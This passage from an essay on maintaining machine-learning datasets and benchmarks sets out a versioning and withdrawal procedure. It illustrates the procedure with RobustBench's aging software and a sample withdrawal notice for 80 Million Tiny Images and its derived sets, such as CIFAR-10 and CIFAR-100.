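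RobustBench's software has aged too. According to its installation page, the latest development version is recommended, and the stable release may fail to download models automatically. The example after the installation instructions loads the 2019 classifier by Carmon and colleagues, so a new user's first experiment may use a model trained partly on withdrawn images.

Maintainers can store the feature code in a container, a package that includes the exact version of every library the code needs. They should add a few input files with the correct output for each, so that anyone who later has to rewrite the code can check whether the new version calculates the same features.

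### A maintenance procedure

1. Number every release. Any change to the items, labels or splits needs a new main number, because scores from before and after it may not be comparable. A correction to the documentation needs only a minor one.
2. Give each version a permanent identifier, such as a DOI. Its page should stay online when the files are gone, so that a link in an old paper leads to an explanation.
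3. Name a maintainer and a successor, preferably an institution. If nobody can continue, the page should state the date on which maintenance ended.
4. Once a year, test a sample of the links, recompute the hashes and install the software on a clean machine.
5. Keep a public log of corrections, with the date, the items affected, the old and new values and the reason. It should also give one published model's score on both versions. Barz and Denzler made this possible for ciFAIR by reporting the error of the same networks before and after their repair.
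6. If the dataset has to be withdrawn, publish a notice that names the affected versions, the known derived datasets and the results that depend on them.

The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images could have published a notice along these lines in 2020:

| What readers have | What the notice could advise |
|---|---|
| The full collection | Stop using it and delete all copies |
| The 500,000 extra images | Do not train new models on them unless someone has inspected every picture |
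| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Continue to use them, because people chose their labels by hand, and report any offensive picture |
| Classifiers trained on the extra images | Keep them for testing, and mark their scores as dependent on withdrawn data |
| The SVHN experiment | Not affected |

The collection's makers may not have known about every dataset derived from it, since nobody has to tell them. They could have searched for papers that cite the collection and asked the people who made the derived sets to add the notice to their own download pages, where most users of those sets would see it.
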